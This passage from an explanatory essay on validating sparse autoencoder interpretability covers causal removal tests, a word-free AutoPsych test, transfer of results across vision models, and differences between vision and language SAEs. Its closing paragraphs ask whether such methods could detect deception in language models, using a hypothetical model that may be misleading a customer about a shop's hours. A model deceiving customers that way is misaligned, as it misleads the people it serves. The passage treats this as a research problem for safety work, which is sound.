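The last step guards against the bias toward familiar features. The researcher would rank all latents by how much removing each one changes the depth estimate, then report how many of the top 100 match no predicted cue. If 70 match none, the list of human cues describes only a small part of what the SAE learned, even if the researcher found every predicted latent.

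The other 70 are difficult to describe in words, because words favour what people can name. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose a test without words in *AutoPsych*. A model of human similarity judgements has to pick the odd one out among images, most of which strongly activate the same latent. This is cheaper than recruiting people, but a latent that groups images for reasons people don't perceive will still score badly, so a low score should not be a reason to leave it out of the report.

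### How far a pass carries over

An SAE that passed the whole test for elevation would deserve more trust on other common visual properties in the same layer of DINOv2, but less on rare ones.

The result might not carry over even to another vision model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE shared by several vision models. Some of its latents that appear to represent perspective and depth were active only for DINOv2. These labels are based on the images that activate the latents, so they need the same testing as Fel's.

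Causal effects also differ between models. Zou and Marttinen found the direction in activation space that separates near objects from far ones, then pushed the two objects' activations further apart along it, keeping the order they already had. On rendered scenes with misleading size, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 50.2% to 90.8%, but Gemma-4-12B's only from 43.2% to 51.8%. On photographs with misleading size, Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 52.6%. A linear probe could read depth almost perfectly from both models' activations on rendered scenes.

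The step from vision to language is larger. Joseph and colleagues found that 300–700 latents were active for each image patch in CLIP, compared with 20–50 for each token in SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. They suggest that the two kinds of model process information differently. However, the number of active latents depends heavily on the sparsity setting, and Fel's SAE for the vision model DINOv2 used only eight per token. The GPT-2 SAEs also came from a different project, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the models. Still, SAEs in the two fields can work in very different conditions, so passing a test in one is weak evidence about the other.

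Safety researchers would particularly like to find abstract features such as deception, and success at finding edges or depth is little evidence that a method can find these. A rendering program has the exact distance to each object, so it can label every scene correctly, but text does not come with such labels for deception. Suppose a model tells a customer that a shop closes at six when it closes at five. The model may have the wrong information, may be playing a character, or may be deceiving the customer. The sentence is the same in all three cases. The cases differ in what the model represents as true and what its answer is meant to achieve, which the interpretability method is supposed to reveal.

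Deception also has no equivalent of tilt or distance that an experimenter could change in small steps while everything else stays the same. Psychologists study lying, but a researcher can't derive a tuning curve from their findings as they could from findings on edges or depth, so nobody can say in advance how strongly a deception latent should respond to a half-truth, a bluff at cards or a polite compliment. The shared-property assumption is weaker too. Perspective follows from geometry, so any visual system has a reason to use it, but nothing similar ensures that a language model represents deception as people do, or as a single feature.

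The baselines and removal tests work on language models, as the experiment with matched control latents showed. But the tasks in that experiment had correct answers, so the researchers could measure the effect as a fall in accuracy. To study deception, they would first need cases in which they knew for certain whether the model had deceived someone.
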